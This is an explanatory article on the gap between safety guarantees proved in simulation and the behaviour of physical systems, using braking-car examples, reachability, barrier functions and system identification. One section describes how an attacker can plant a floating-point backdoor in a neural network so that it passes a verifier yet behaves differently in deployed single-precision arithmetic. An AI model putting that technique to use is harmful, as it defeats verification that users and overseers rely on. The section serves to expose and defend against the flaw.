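# Whether safety guarantees proved in simulation hold for physical systems

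## What a guarantee proved in simulation claims

Control engineering deals with machines and processes that need steering while they run, such as a car staying in its lane, a drone flying in gusty wind, or a power grid whose supply has to match demand from second to second. Engineers do much of this work in simulators, where tests are cheap and a crash hurts nobody. Simulators matter even more for machine learning, because a learning system may need more trials than a real robot would survive. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, credit simulators that run thousands of robots in parallel with much of the recent progress in legged walking, agile flight and object handling. For some simulated systems, engineers can go beyond testing and prove mathematically that the system never enters a dangerous state. Such a proof applies to the equations that describe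 the simulated system and does not by itself establish that a physical car on the road is safe.

The physical system, such as a factory, a car or a power grid, is the *plant*. A *model* is a mathematical description of the plant, and a *simulator* is a model that a computer can run. The *controller* is the rule that turns measurements into actions, and a trained controller is also called a *policy*. Its actions change the plant, and it uses the new measurements to choose its next actions. The controller and plant together form a *closed loop*, as do the controller and model in a simulation. A *specification* states precisely what must always or never happen, for instance that a car never reaches a wall while moving. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how the model and the plant behave under the same inputs.

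Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this difference between environments, which they call the reality gap, from the performance gap $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, where $J$ is the average score that a policy $\pi$ earns. A crude simulator can still produce a small performance gap if the policy is insensitive to the simulator's errors. It can also produce a large one, because training favours any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that works only because of errors in the simulated physics. Even a tiny performance gap is weak evidence of safety, because $J$ is an average. A policy with the same average score in simulation and reality may still hit the wall in one real run out of a thousand.

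### From the model to the plant

The step from a proof to a safe machine is an inference with two premises:

1. The model, under this controller, meets the specification.
2. The plant conforms to the model.
3. Therefore the plant, under this controller, meets the specification.

The first premise is a theorem, but the second is a claim about the world that further mathematics about the model can't settle. *Conformance* here means some defined relation between model and plant under which the property carries over, even if the two are not identical. In *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026), for example, the relation is that the two systems stay close and the certificate keeps a suitable margin.

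Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the inference as a formula:

$$(m, x \models \hat G) \wedge (u \models A) \Rightarrow (w, e \models G)$$

The model $m$, together with material such as training data $x$, satisfies an abstract guarantee $\hat G$. The real system $w$, in its operating conditions $e$, is supposed to satisfy the operational guarantee $G$. The assumption $A$, a statement about the whole configuration $u = (w, e, m, x)$, connects the two guarantees. One example of $A$ is that the data arriving in operation follow the same distribution as the data used for training and calibration. Someone has to check this on the physical robot, because it may be true or false of a given robot on a given day.

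Computer scientist André Platzer's group builds KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that mix software with physical motion. One of its textbook proofs concerns a bouncing ball. Platzer (2019) points out in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that an engineer could rename the ball's file "car" and prove it again without making any car safer.

The proof about the bouncing ball shows that a ball dropped from height $H$ never rises above $H$, assuming that it loses no energy when it bounces. Real balls do lose energy, so the assumption is false, but they still never rise above $H$. A physical system can therefore be safe even when the proof's assumption about it is false, though the proof then gives no reason to think so. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) argues that measurements from the running system are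 needed to find out whether a model represents the surroundings and the actuators faithfully.

Some proposals in AI safety rest on the same inference. They would build a formal model of an AI system's surroundings, called a *world model*, and let the system take only actions proved to meet the specification in that model. Such a proof would protect people only to the extent that the real surroundings, including people, match the world model.

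### A car braking before a wall

For example, a car drives towards a wall at $v = 10$ m/s and brakes with constant deceleration $a$. It stops after $v^2/(2a)$ metres. If the model has $a = 5$ m/s², the stopping distance is 10 m. In the model, a car that starts braking 11 m before the wall therefore provably stops 1 m short of it.

If the real brakes deliver 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop but has only 11 m. It hits the wall at $\sqrt{100 - 2 \cdot 4 \cdot 11} \approx 3.5$ m/s, even though the proof contains no mistakes.

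The usual fix is to prove the property for a range of models instead of a single one. For example, the proof might allow any deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s² and a delay of up to 0.1 s before the brakes respond. The deviations from the model that the proof allows are called the *disturbance set*. In the worst case, with the longest delay and the weakest brakes, the car travels 1 m at full speed before the brakes respond and another 12.5 m while braking. A car that starts braking 13.5 m away is therefore safe for every combination in the set.

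With the repair, a car with good brakes and no delay will stop 3.5 m short of where it could have. The second premise remains, but it is weaker and so easier to satisfy. It now requires a deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s² and a delay of at most 0.1 s, where before it required a deceleration of 5 m/s². The new premise is also false on a wet road that allows only 3.5 m/s².

### Two forms of proof

Most safety proofs for such systems use one of two methods. The first computes the *reachable set*, all the states that the system can get into from given starting states, inputs and disturbances, and checks whether it includes any unsafe states. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) applies this method to autonomous vehicles, where it can be used to check whether a car could leave its lane within a finite time. The braking car can reach any position from 0 to 13.5 m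 past the point where the driver starts to brake, so it cannot reach a wall at 14 m.

For more complicated equations nobody can compute the exact set, and engineers compute a larger one that certainly contains it. If $\hat{\mathcal R}$ is this over-approximation for the period from 0 to $T$ and $\mathcal U$ the unsafe set, the test is

$$\hat{\mathcal R}([0,T]) \cap \mathcal U = \varnothing.$$

*Safe & Robust Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems* (2017) accepts over-approximation because at worst it makes the analysis reject a safe system. If the computed set for the car extended to 14.2 m, the test would fail for the wall at 14 m even though no modelled car can get there. Loose sets therefore rule out usable designs, and *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances* (2023) prefers tight ones. *Power System CBFs* (2026) applies the test to power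 grids, where passing it establishes that the "true reachable set" is safe. "True" here means the exact set for the equations that model the grid, rather than the set for the physical grid.

The second route looks for an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system cannot leave once it is inside. A function $h$ of the state describes the set, with $h \geq 0$ inside and $h = 0$ on the edge. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the basic result to the mathematician Nagumo in the 1940s. If $h is smooth and its slope doesn't vanish on the edge, the set is invariant exactly when $\dot h \geq 0$ everywhere on the edge, which means that wherever the system touches the edge, it is moving inward or along it. This condition doesn't involve a final time, so the guarantee holds indefinitely, whereas a reachable set usually covers a limited period.

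For the car, let $d$ be the distance to the wall and take

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

the room that would be left after a full stop. Under full braking $\dot d = -v$ and $\dot v = -a$, so $\dot h = -v + v = 0$. The car keeps whatever room it had, and if $h$ starts at zero or above, it stays there.

With real brakes of strength $b$, the same calculation gives $\dot h = -v(1 - b/a)$. For $b = 4$ and $a = 5$ this is $-0.2v$, so $h$ shrinks by 20 cm for every metre travelled. For the car that began 11 m away with $h = 1$ m, $h$ falls to zero after 5 m of braking, when the car is 6 m from the wall and still moving at about 7.7 m/s. As it continues, it leaves the set that, according to the theorem, it could never leave.

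A *control barrier function* $h$ requires that at every state some available action achieves $\dot h \geq -\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The system may approach the edge, but the closer it gets, the more slowly it has to approach. A safety filter can then take a command from a driver or a learned policy and change it as little as possible to satisfy the inequality. *Structured Proofs for Adversarial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses a related method for braking, which predicts the vehicle's position at the next decision or at standstill, whichever comes first, and checks that position against the limit before accepting the control choice.

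Ames and colleagues acknowledge that noise and modelling errors might push a real system out of the safe set, but respond that the same controllers drive it back in. This is useful for a robot that drifts slightly over a marked line, but comes too late for a car that hits a wall just outside the safe set. The claim that the system returns is also a theorem about the model, not the physical system.

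### How much a guarantee promises

The braking proof gives a *worst-case guarantee*, meaning that the specification holds for every deviation in the disturbance set. The guarantee involves no probabilities, and it does not cover deviations outside the set, even slightly.

A *probabilistic guarantee* bounds the *violation probability*, the chance that a newly drawn case breaks the specification. Suppose the brakes respond at once and every deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s² is equally likely. A gap of 12.4 m is enough only if the deceleration is at least 4.03 m/s², so about 3% of stops end in a collision with the wall. Engineers may accept a small violation probability in exchange for a shorter gap, but the distribution is now part of the model and must be justified like the rest of it.

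Engineers usually don't know the distribution and have only a sample from it. From the sample they can derive a *statistical guarantee*, which combines a probability with a confidence level. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) compare model and hardware in $N$ independent random trials and keep the largest discrepancy. They prove that, with confidence at least $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N$, a new trial exceeds this value with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The same reasoning works for stopping distances. If engineers measure 59 random stops and note the longest, they can say with a little over 95% confidence that the next stop has at most a 5% chance of being longer. The confidence is below 100% because the 59 stops may, by bad luck, have been unusually short. The next stop also has to come from the same distribution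 as the others, so 59 stops on dry asphalt support no conclusion about ice.

A long record of successful runs is also evidence, even without such a theorem. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) rank this empirical evidence below formal and statistical evidence because it does not guarantee that rare cases will go equally well. They also note that formal guarantees are invalid outside their stated assumptions, and this limit can matter more than the ranking.

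*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) reports a test of a controller for a small wheeled robot. The controller had been designed in earlier work to allow for a gap between model and simulator, on the assumption that the simulator had no randomness. In 1,000 runs from one starting point in a simulator that did have randomness, the robot collided 44 times. A second simulator stood in for the physical world, so 4.4% is not a failure rate for real robots. The result does show that a single false assumption, here about noise, can undo a design that already allowed for an imperfect model.

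### How the second premise can be false

A model can differ from the physical system in many ways. The proof for the car in the table shows that it stops within 13.5 m if its brakes decelerate it by at least 4 m/s² and the delay is at most 0.1 s. Each row changes one thing.

| Source of mismatch | What is different | Distance the car needs |
|---|---|---|
| Numerics | The simulator moves in steps of 0.1 s and updates speed before position | 13.5 m, but the simulation shows 13.0 m |
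| Dynamics | With a full load the brakes manage only 3.8 m/s² | 14.2 m |
| Sensing | The speedometer shows 10 m/s when the car is doing 10.5 | 14.8 m |
| Environment | A wet road limits deceleration to 3.5 m/s² | 15.3 m |
| Implementation | The software in the car adds another 0.1 s of delay | 14.5 m |
| Change over time | Worn brake pads deliver 3.6 m/s² | 14.9 m |

These changes are ordinary. Aljalbout and colleagues list dozens like them in robotics. Simulators may treat flexible parts as rigid, assume that motors respond instantly when real ones lag, use simple bell-curve noise in place of sensor errors that depend on temperature and motion, or ignore the drop in a battery's voltage under load. Such differences also compound. A car with the wrong speedometer, the wet road and the extra delay together needs about 17.9 m, and the excess is larger than the three separate excesses combined.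 In a closed loop that keeps correcting itself, a wrong measurement also leads to a wrong action, which puts the plant in a state it would not otherwise have visited. *Physical AI* (2026) states without qualification that the loop amplifies a gap of any kind.

The same work describes a failure that can occur even when both premises hold. A robot pushes a part into a fixture, and the simulation counts the attempt as a success once the part is deep enough, although a real fixture would not hold it. The specification is at fault, because the plant may meet it without doing what anyone wanted.

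Published guarantees state assumptions about the model more often than assumptions about sensing. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance. Of the labels they gave these assumptions, 53.8% concerned the model and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. The proportions depend on which papers they chose and how they labelled the assumptions, but the imbalance is large. They also found that perception assumptions supported safety claims less often than they supported claims about feasibility or performance. An engineer who wants to reuse such a guarantee on a car with a different camera may therefore find no stated condition that the camera must meet.

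## Numerical errors in simulation and how to bound them

A computer does not solve a model's equations exactly, so a simulation's results can differ from the model's exact solution as well as from the plant's behavior. This is why the simulated car stopped after 13.0 m when the exact solution is 13.5 m. In each step of 0.1 s, the simulator lowers the speed and then moves the car at the lower speed for the whole step. Over the stop, the error adds up to the distance the car travels in half a step at its initial speed, which is 0.05 s × 10 m/s = 0.5 m. Steps of 0.01 s reduce the error to 5 cm.

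Rounding adds a second error. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$. In double precision, the usual format for scientific computing, the result can be 0 because the computer rounds $2^{53} + 1$ to $2^{53}$. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 1.

A simulator can also miss events that happen between steps. A car at 10 m/s moves 1 m in a 0.1 s step, so it may be in front of a 50 cm barrier at one step and past it at the next. Even a perfect run covers only one starting state. According to Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, the verification tool CORA first simulates random runs to look for violations, then confirms any it finds with a reachable-set computation, because "simulations are not sound". An ordinary run therefore can't prove that a model is safe or, strictly speaking,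 that it is unsafe.

### The Patriot clock

On 25 February 1991 a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The US General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to how the battery's computer handled time. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. To predict where a Scud would appear next, the computer converted this count into a real number, using registers only 24 bits long.

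One tenth has no finite binary expansion. It is 0.000110011001100… with the pattern repeating forever. If one of the 24 bits holds the sign, 23 remain, and cutting the expansion after 23 places makes every tenth too small by about $9.54 \times 10^{-8}$ s. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths, so the error is

$$3{,}600{,}000 \times 9.54 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{s} \approx 0.343\ \text{s},$$

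which agrees with the 0.3433 s in GAO's table. A Scud travels far in that time. GAO puts the shift of the *range gate*, the region in which the radar looked for the missile, at 687 m. A shift of 137 m, after 20 hours, was already enough to lose the target.

Two weeks earlier the Army had received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the range gate after 8 hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run the system that long. On 21 February they warned of "very long run times" but did not specify how many hours, although they could have extrapolated a figure from the Israeli data. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. The error grew slowly, and restarting the system every few hours, which took about a minute, would have kept it harmless. The Ariane 5 failure of 1996, by contrast, occurred because one number was too large for its format.

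### Validated integration

*Validated integration* computes a solution along with bounds on it. It replaces each number with an interval guaranteed to contain the true value, and rounds the lower end down and the upper end up so that rounding can only widen the interval.

Suppose the braking car also has air drag, so that its speed obeys

$$\dot v = f(v) = -4 - 0.01v^2, \qquad v(0) = 10.$$

We want its speed after a step of $h = 0.1$ s. The method first needs a rough interval $B$ that contains the speed during the whole step, called an *a priori enclosure*. It guesses one and checks whether

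$$10 + [0,h] \cdot f(B) \subseteq B.$$

The guess $B = [9.6, 10]$ fails because the left side is $[9.5, 10]$, which is not contained in $B$. Widening the guess to $B = [9.4, 10]$ leaves the left side unchanged, and it now fits inside $B$.

The check works because of the *Picard operator*, which takes any candidate curve $v(t)$ and returns the curve $10 + \int_0^t f(v(s))\,ds$. The true solution is the curve that the operator leaves unchanged. If the inclusion holds, the operator maps every curve inside $B$ to a curve inside $B$, and a fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the true solution lies inside $B$.

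The second stage uses $B$ to get a much tighter result. Taylor's theorem gives

$$v(h) = v(0) + h f(v(0)) + \frac{h^2}{2}\,\ddot v(\tau)$$

for some unknown time $\tau$ during the step. Here $\ddot v = 0.08v + 0.0002v^3$, and since $v$ stays in $B$, this lies between 0.918 and 1. The speed after 0.1 s is therefore between 9.5045 and 9.5050 m/s. An ordinary first-order step drops the last term and gives 9.5 m/s, a value which the calculation has just ruled out.

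Real tools use more terms and many variables. JuliaReach, an open-source tool for computing reachable sets, starts with an ordinary Taylor series (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*). It then bounds the remainder with intervals and checks them with a Picard iteration. If the check fails, it widens the intervals or shortens the step.

### The wrapping effect and better sets

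With several variables, intervals form a box, and the computed box can grow even when the true set of states does not. For example, a frictionless oscillator, $\dot x = y$ and $\dot y = -x$, rotates every point around the origin. If the initial set is the square of points whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1, then after an eighth of a turn it stands on its corner, and the smallest upright box around it reaches from −1.41 to 1.41 in each coordinate. If the next step starts from that box, the box grows by another factor of 1.41. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the computed box reaches from −16 to 16.

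This is the *wrapping effect*, and smaller steps make it worse here. With 16 steps per turn, the box grows about 72-fold each turn, and this factor approaches $e^{2\pi} \approx 535$ as the steps shrink. The enclosure is still correct, but it is too large to be useful for proving that the oscillator avoids an unsafe region.

One remedy is to use sets that can turn. A *zonotope* consists of a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_i$, called generators:

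$$Z = \Big\{ c + \sum_{i=1}^{p} \alpha_i g_i \;:\; -1 \leq \alpha_i \leq 1 \Big\}.$$

The square is a zonotope with two generators. The program rotates it by rotating its centre and generators, which adds no error apart from rounding. The same is true for every linear map. But new disturbances add generators at each step, so tools occasionally have to merge some, which makes the set slightly larger.

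Nonlinear equations can produce curved sets, which a zonotope can't match exactly because its sides are flat. A *Taylor model* describes a curved set with a polynomial in the uncertain quantities, plus a small interval that covers everything the polynomial leaves out. If the car's deceleration is $4.5 + 0.5r$ with $r$ between −1 and 1, then its speed and position after $t$ seconds are both polynomials in the same $r$. A box bounds speed and position separately, so it loses this connection and includes states that combine the speed of a car with weak brakes and the position of a car with strong ones.

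Sound enclosures of the same solutions can differ greatly in width depending on the method used. In the competition that Geretti and colleagues report, four tools computed the reachable set of a seven-variable model of enzyme activity over 20 time units. From the largest starting set, the final range for one variable was 0.031 wide with JuliaReach, 0.060 with CORA, 0.21 with Ariadne and 2.07 with DynIbex, so the widest range was more than 60 times as wide as the narrowest.

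### Switches and collisions

Many models switch between modes that have different equations, for example when a robot's foot touches the ground. In these *hybrid systems*, a condition called a *guard* determines when the switch happens. An ordinary simulator usually detects a switch by checking whether some quantity has changed sign since the last step. If the quantity crosses zero and comes back within one step, the simulator does not detect the switch.

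A validated tool instead intersects the reachable set with the guard and continues from an enclosure of the intersection. This becomes difficult when only part of the set crosses. In one benchmark in the report by Geretti and colleagues, a predator-prey cycle passes a circular guard almost tangentially. Trajectories from some starting states enter and leave the circle once, while others do so twice, and the tools had to track both histories. Ariadne, CORA, DynIbex and JuliaReach all succeeded, taking between 1.6 and 81 seconds. In another benchmark, a spacecraft approaching a station may abort at any moment within a 30-minute window. Ariadne generated so many separate trajectories that it could not finish.

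Contact can also produce infinitely many events in a finite time. Suppose a bouncing ball loses half its speed at each bounce, and the first flight between bounces takes 1 s. The next flights take 0.5 s, 0.25 s and so on, so the ball completes infinitely many bounces in 2 s. A program that simulates the bounces one at a time never reaches 2 s. *Chattering* is a similar problem, in which a controller switches back and forth across a boundary ever faster. Engineers can avoid both by requiring a minimum time between switches or by adding a separate mode for rest or sliding, but the proof then applies to the altered model.

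Another approach turns safety into a logical question, such as "is there a starting state and a time at which the car reaches the wall?" No algorithm can answer every such question exactly once the formulas contain functions like sine. *Delta-decidability* avoids this limit by allowing a small error $\delta$. For formulas with bounded variables, the solver dReal returns either "unsat" or "delta-sat". "Unsat" means that the original formula has no solution, so the modelled car can't reach the wall. "Delta-sat" means that the formula has a solution once every inequality is loosened by up to $\delta$.

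A car that needs exactly 13.5 m to stop never reaches a wall at 13.5005 m. With $\delta = 1$ mm, dReal may still return "delta-sat", because under the loosened question, a car at 13.4995 m counts as touching the wall. This matters little for a physical car, since half a millimetre is too small a margin to rely on.

### What current tools can handle

ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" in which developers try their verification tools on the same benchmarks, and the tools are not ranked. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) covers linear models, and Geretti and colleagues cover nonlinear ones. The table gives results for the two tools that took part in both categories.

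| Model | State variables | CORA | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat in a block (linear) | 125,000 | 1,193 s | not solved |
| Heat in a block (linear) | 1,000,000 | not solved | not solved |
| Random system (linear) | 5,000 | 26.7 s | not solved |
| Car powertrain with gaps between gears (linear, hybrid) | 51 | 227 s | 0.009 s |
| Car following a planned path (nonlinear) | 10 | 152 s | 32 s |
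| Enzyme activity, largest starting set (nonlinear) | 7 | 248 s | 0.9 s |
| Two coupled oscillators (nonlinear) | 5 | 571 s | 0.4 s |
| Power grid after a fault (nonlinear) | 15, plus 27 algebraic | 299 s | not supported |

JuliaReach also solved the heat problem with 125,000 variables in 3,180 s, but only at separate points in time, so the result does not cover the moments between them. The run times for the car following a path are not quite comparable either. CORA's result holds for disturbances that can change at any moment, whereas JuliaReach's holds only for unknown but constant disturbances, which is a weaker safety claim.

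Developers usually tune their tools by hand for each benchmark. The random systems test the tools without this tuning, because the server generates the systems only at evaluation time. On these, CORA solved every size up to 5,000 variables, while JuliaReach stopped at 100. Tuning also explains some of the progress from year to year. On the hardest version of a chemical reaction model, JuliaReach took 3,810 s in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) and 217 s a year later, partly because its developers found better settings.

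A symbolic proof can avoid numerical error altogether. For that reaction, the task was to show that the sum of three concentrations stays nearly constant. Using the fact that their rates of change add up to exactly zero, KeYmaera X took 0.2 s to prove this for all parameter values. Few properties can be proved this easily, though, and KeYmaera X could not handle the power grid at all. PRoTECT, which searches for barrier functions, found one for the coupled oscillators, but only to within a numerical tolerance of $10^{-7}$, so a full proof would also need an argument that the tolerance is harmless.

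Two other established tools did not directly enter the nonlinear category in 2026. *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (2020) lists Flow\*, which uses Taylor models, as a participant. CROWN-Reach, a tool for neural-network controllers, now uses Flow\* to compute the plant's motion. Mathematicians use CAPD, a library for validated integration, mainly for computer-assisted proofs about chaotic systems.

The neural-network category had 12 benchmarks. The controllers Sasaki and colleagues describe include networks with five layers of 20 neurons and one with a single hidden layer of 500. A walking robot with 30 joints has at least 60 state variables for positions and speeds, and it makes and breaks contacts as it moves. The nonlinear results are for far simpler systems than this, although the linear results are for systems with far more state variables.

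### Verified networks that behave differently when deployed

Rounding also affects the controller. A typical proof about a neural network image classifier shows that it is robust, meaning that every input within a small distance of a given image gets the same label. A verifier is *sound* if every property it declares true is true. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can make verifiers unsound. They efficiently found inputs to an existing network that contradicted a verifier's robustness results, and they constructed networks that made another verifier return wrong results.

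Szász and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues that exploited numerical weaknesses in the optimisation solver a verifier relied on. More careful arithmetic in the verifier can stop such an attack. Szász and colleagues argue that it can't stop their own attack, because even a verifier that calculates perfectly analyses something other than the deployed network. The verifier bounds the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network runs in floating-point arithmetic, and the order of its operations may depend on the hardware and even change from run to run.

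The sum $s = 2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ equals 1 in exact arithmetic and in double precision, but 0 in single precision. An attacker can build it into a network so that $s = 1$ leaves the output alone and $s = 0$ triggers other behaviour, such as swapping the two classes. A verifier that uses exact or double-precision arithmetic then proves robustness only for the unaltered behaviour, while a user who runs the network in single precision gets the other behaviour for every input. Other versions of the attack depend on the order of additions, and every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested was vulnerable.

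These backdoors require an attacker who can shape the network and knows something about the computer that will run it. In an untampered network, rounding differences are usually tiny, and a proof with some margin would probably still hold, but Jia and Rinard's search shows that a proof without margin may not hold. A more thorough solution is to bound the rounding error in the arithmetic that the deployed network uses. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known bound on rounding error, and verified compilers can extend some proofs about real arithmetic to machine code.

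### Why physics engines lie outside these guarantees

Most robot policies learn in fast physics engines, which make a further approximation. For rigid bodies, the gap $\phi$ between a foot and the floor and the contact force $\lambda$ satisfy

$$\phi \geq 0, \qquad \lambda \geq 0, \qquad \phi\lambda = 0.$$

A robot's foot can't enter the floor, and the floor pushes on the foot only when they touch. These conditions make the force jump at impact. A robot with four feet has 16 combinations of feet on and off the ground, and slipping adds more.

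Engines therefore often soften the contact. In the simplest version, the floor acts as a spring that pushes back with a force $kd$ on a foot that sinks in by a depth $d$. A 10 kg robot on a floor with $k = 10{,}000$ N/m sinks in by about 1 cm. A stiffer floor would be more realistic but slower to simulate. With the stepping method of the car simulator above, the simulation of a mass $m$ on such a spring is stable only if the step is shorter than $2\sqrt{m/k}$, which is 63 ms here. With $k = 10^8$ N/m, the limit drops to 0.63 ms, and the engine needs 100 times as many steps. MuJoCo, a widely used engine, has a more refined contact model, but it also lets bodies overlap slightly.

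Physics engines built for training take fixed steps without bounding the truncation error, and many stop their contact solver after a set number of iterations. On graphics processors, they often use single precision and add numbers in an order that can vary. These choices suit training, where a policy needs millions of fast trials and can tolerate small errors. But they don't produce an interval guaranteed to contain the solution, so even a million safe runs in the engine don't prove that the solutions to the equations of rigid contact are safe.

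One could instead treat the engine's program as the model and try to prove safety for it. The softened floor would then be part of the model, and time-step error would no longer count as an error. But the proof would have to cover the engine's contact solver and its rounding, and it would prove safety on a floor that the robot sinks into by a centimetre.

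## Estimating a model from data with certified error bounds

Even a sound solution of a model's equations depends on the numbers in those equations. The proof for the braking car allowed any deceleration between 4 and 5 m/s², and an engineer usually gets those two numbers from measurements. *System identification* means estimating a model from recorded inputs and measurements. The usual method is least squares, which picks the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors.

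Suppose an engineer measures the car's deceleration in three stops and gets 4.6, 4.9 and 4.5 m/s². Least squares gives the average, 4.67 m/s², and a car with that deceleration needs 10.7 m to stop from 10 m/s. But the average is an estimate, and the real brakes may be weaker, so a safety proof needs a range that contains the true value, either with certainty or with a stated confidence.

### Keeping every value that fits the data

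*Set-membership identification* derives such a range from a limit on the measurement error. If the instrument is never off by more than 0.3 m/s², a reading of 4.6 means the true deceleration is between 4.3 and 4.9. The reading of 4.9 allows 4.6 to 5.2, and the reading of 4.5 allows 4.2 to 4.8. Assuming the brakes worked equally well in all three stops, only values from 4.6 to 4.8 fit all the readings. In the worst case, 4.6 m/s², the car needs 10.9 m to stop.

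With several parameters, collected in a vector $\theta$, the same idea gives the set

$$\Theta = \{\theta : |y_t - \varphi_t^\top \theta| \leq \eta \ \text{ for every measurement } t\},$$

where $y_t$ is a measurement, $\varphi_t$ holds the known inputs and earlier measurements, and $\eta$ is the limit on the error. Each new measurement can only shrink the set. According to *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy* (2020), the approach needs no probabilistic assumptions, only the data and the noise limits.

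The safe stopping distance therefore depends on the noise limit. If errors can reach 0.6 m/s², the same three readings allow a deceleration anywhere from 4.3 to 5.1 m/s², and the car may need 11.6 m to stop. If an engineer wrongly assumed a limit of 0.3 m/s² and left 10.9 m, the car could hit the wall at about 2.5 m/s.

The data can show that a limit is too small. With a limit of 0.15, no deceleration fits all three readings, so the engineer knows that something is wrong. With a limit of 0.2, only 4.7 m/s² fits, so the method reports no uncertainty. A limit that is too optimistic can therefore produce the most precise answer if it is just large enough to fit the data.

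A limit that is too large is safe, but it keeps the estimated range too wide no matter how much data is collected. If the true errors stay within 0.3 m/s² and the engineer assumes 0.6, the range never becomes narrower than 0.6 m/s². *On the Sample Complexity of Set Membership Estimation for Linear Systems* (2024) analyses how fast such sets shrink, and lists learning tight noise limits as future work.

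The choice of experiment also matters, because data from gentle braking reveals little about hard braking. *Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (2026) studies how to choose inputs that guarantee a desired accuracy from a finite amount of data. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only systems whose output depends on a fixed number of past inputs.

### Confidence regions from a limited number of runs

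Statistical methods replace the hard limit with assumptions about how the noise is distributed. Much of the theory concerns the linear model

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

in which the state $x_t$ lists $n$ quantities such as positions and speeds, $u_t$ lists $p$ inputs, and $w_t$ is a random disturbance. Classical results describe what happens as the amount of data goes to infinity, but a safety argument needs a bound for the data at hand.

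Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, prove one for $N$ separate runs with random inputs. Each run starts from the same state, and the estimate uses only its last step, so that the samples are independent. If $N \geq 8(n+p) + 16\log(4/\delta)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the estimate $\hat B$ satisfies

$$\|\hat B - B\| \leq \frac{16\,\sigma_w}{\sigma_u}\sqrt{\frac{(n+2p)\log(36/\delta)}{N}},$$

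where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of the disturbances and the inputs. The same event includes a similar bound for $A$. In that bound, a measure of how strongly inputs and disturbances move the system in its least responsive direction takes the place of $\sigma_u$.

For a system with two states and one input, and inputs ten times as strong as the disturbances, the error in $B$ is at most 0.82 after 100 runs and 0.082 after 10,000, with 95% confidence. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of runs, so each further decimal digit takes 100 times as much data.

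The factor 16 makes the bound conservative, so Dean and colleagues also offer a *bootstrap*, which simulates many new data sets from the fitted model, refits the model to each, and takes a high percentile of the resulting errors as the bound. This bound is usually tighter but holds only approximately, and they recommend the proven bounds for mission-critical systems. The bootstrap also can't detect that the plant is nonlinear, because it simulates every data set from a linear model. Both methods need $\sigma_w$, which Dean and colleagues assume is known or estimated from data.

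Many engineers have one long recording instead of many separate runs, and its successive states depend on one another. Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Without Mixing*, show that least squares still works well for a stable system without inputs. After enough steps $T$, the error is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\,\log(d/\delta)}{T\,\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma_\infty)}},$$

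where $d$ is the number of states and $\lambda_{\min}(\Gamma_\infty)$ measures how far the noise moves the system in the direction it moves least. For a single state with $x_{t+1} = a x_t + w_t$, the error is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-|a|)/T}$. By this rate, a system with $a = 0.99$ has about a seventh of the error of one with $a = 0.5$. Earlier analyses suggested the opposite, because a system that forgets slowly yields less independent samples. But its state also travels further and stands out more clearly against the next disturbance.

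These theorems assume Gaussian disturbances. If the errors in the braking data are Gaussian, a standard *t*-interval doesn't require knowing their standard deviation, because it estimates that from the same three readings. The 95% confidence interval is 4.15 to 5.18 m/s², so the car may need 12.0 m to stop.

Instead of assuming a Gaussian distribution, an engineer can assume only that the three errors are independent and that each is as likely to be positive as negative. The true deceleration then lies outside the range of the readings, 4.5 to 4.9, only if all three errors have the same sign. This has a probability of 1/4, so the range has exactly 75% confidence. With ten readings, the range from smallest to largest would have 99.8% confidence.

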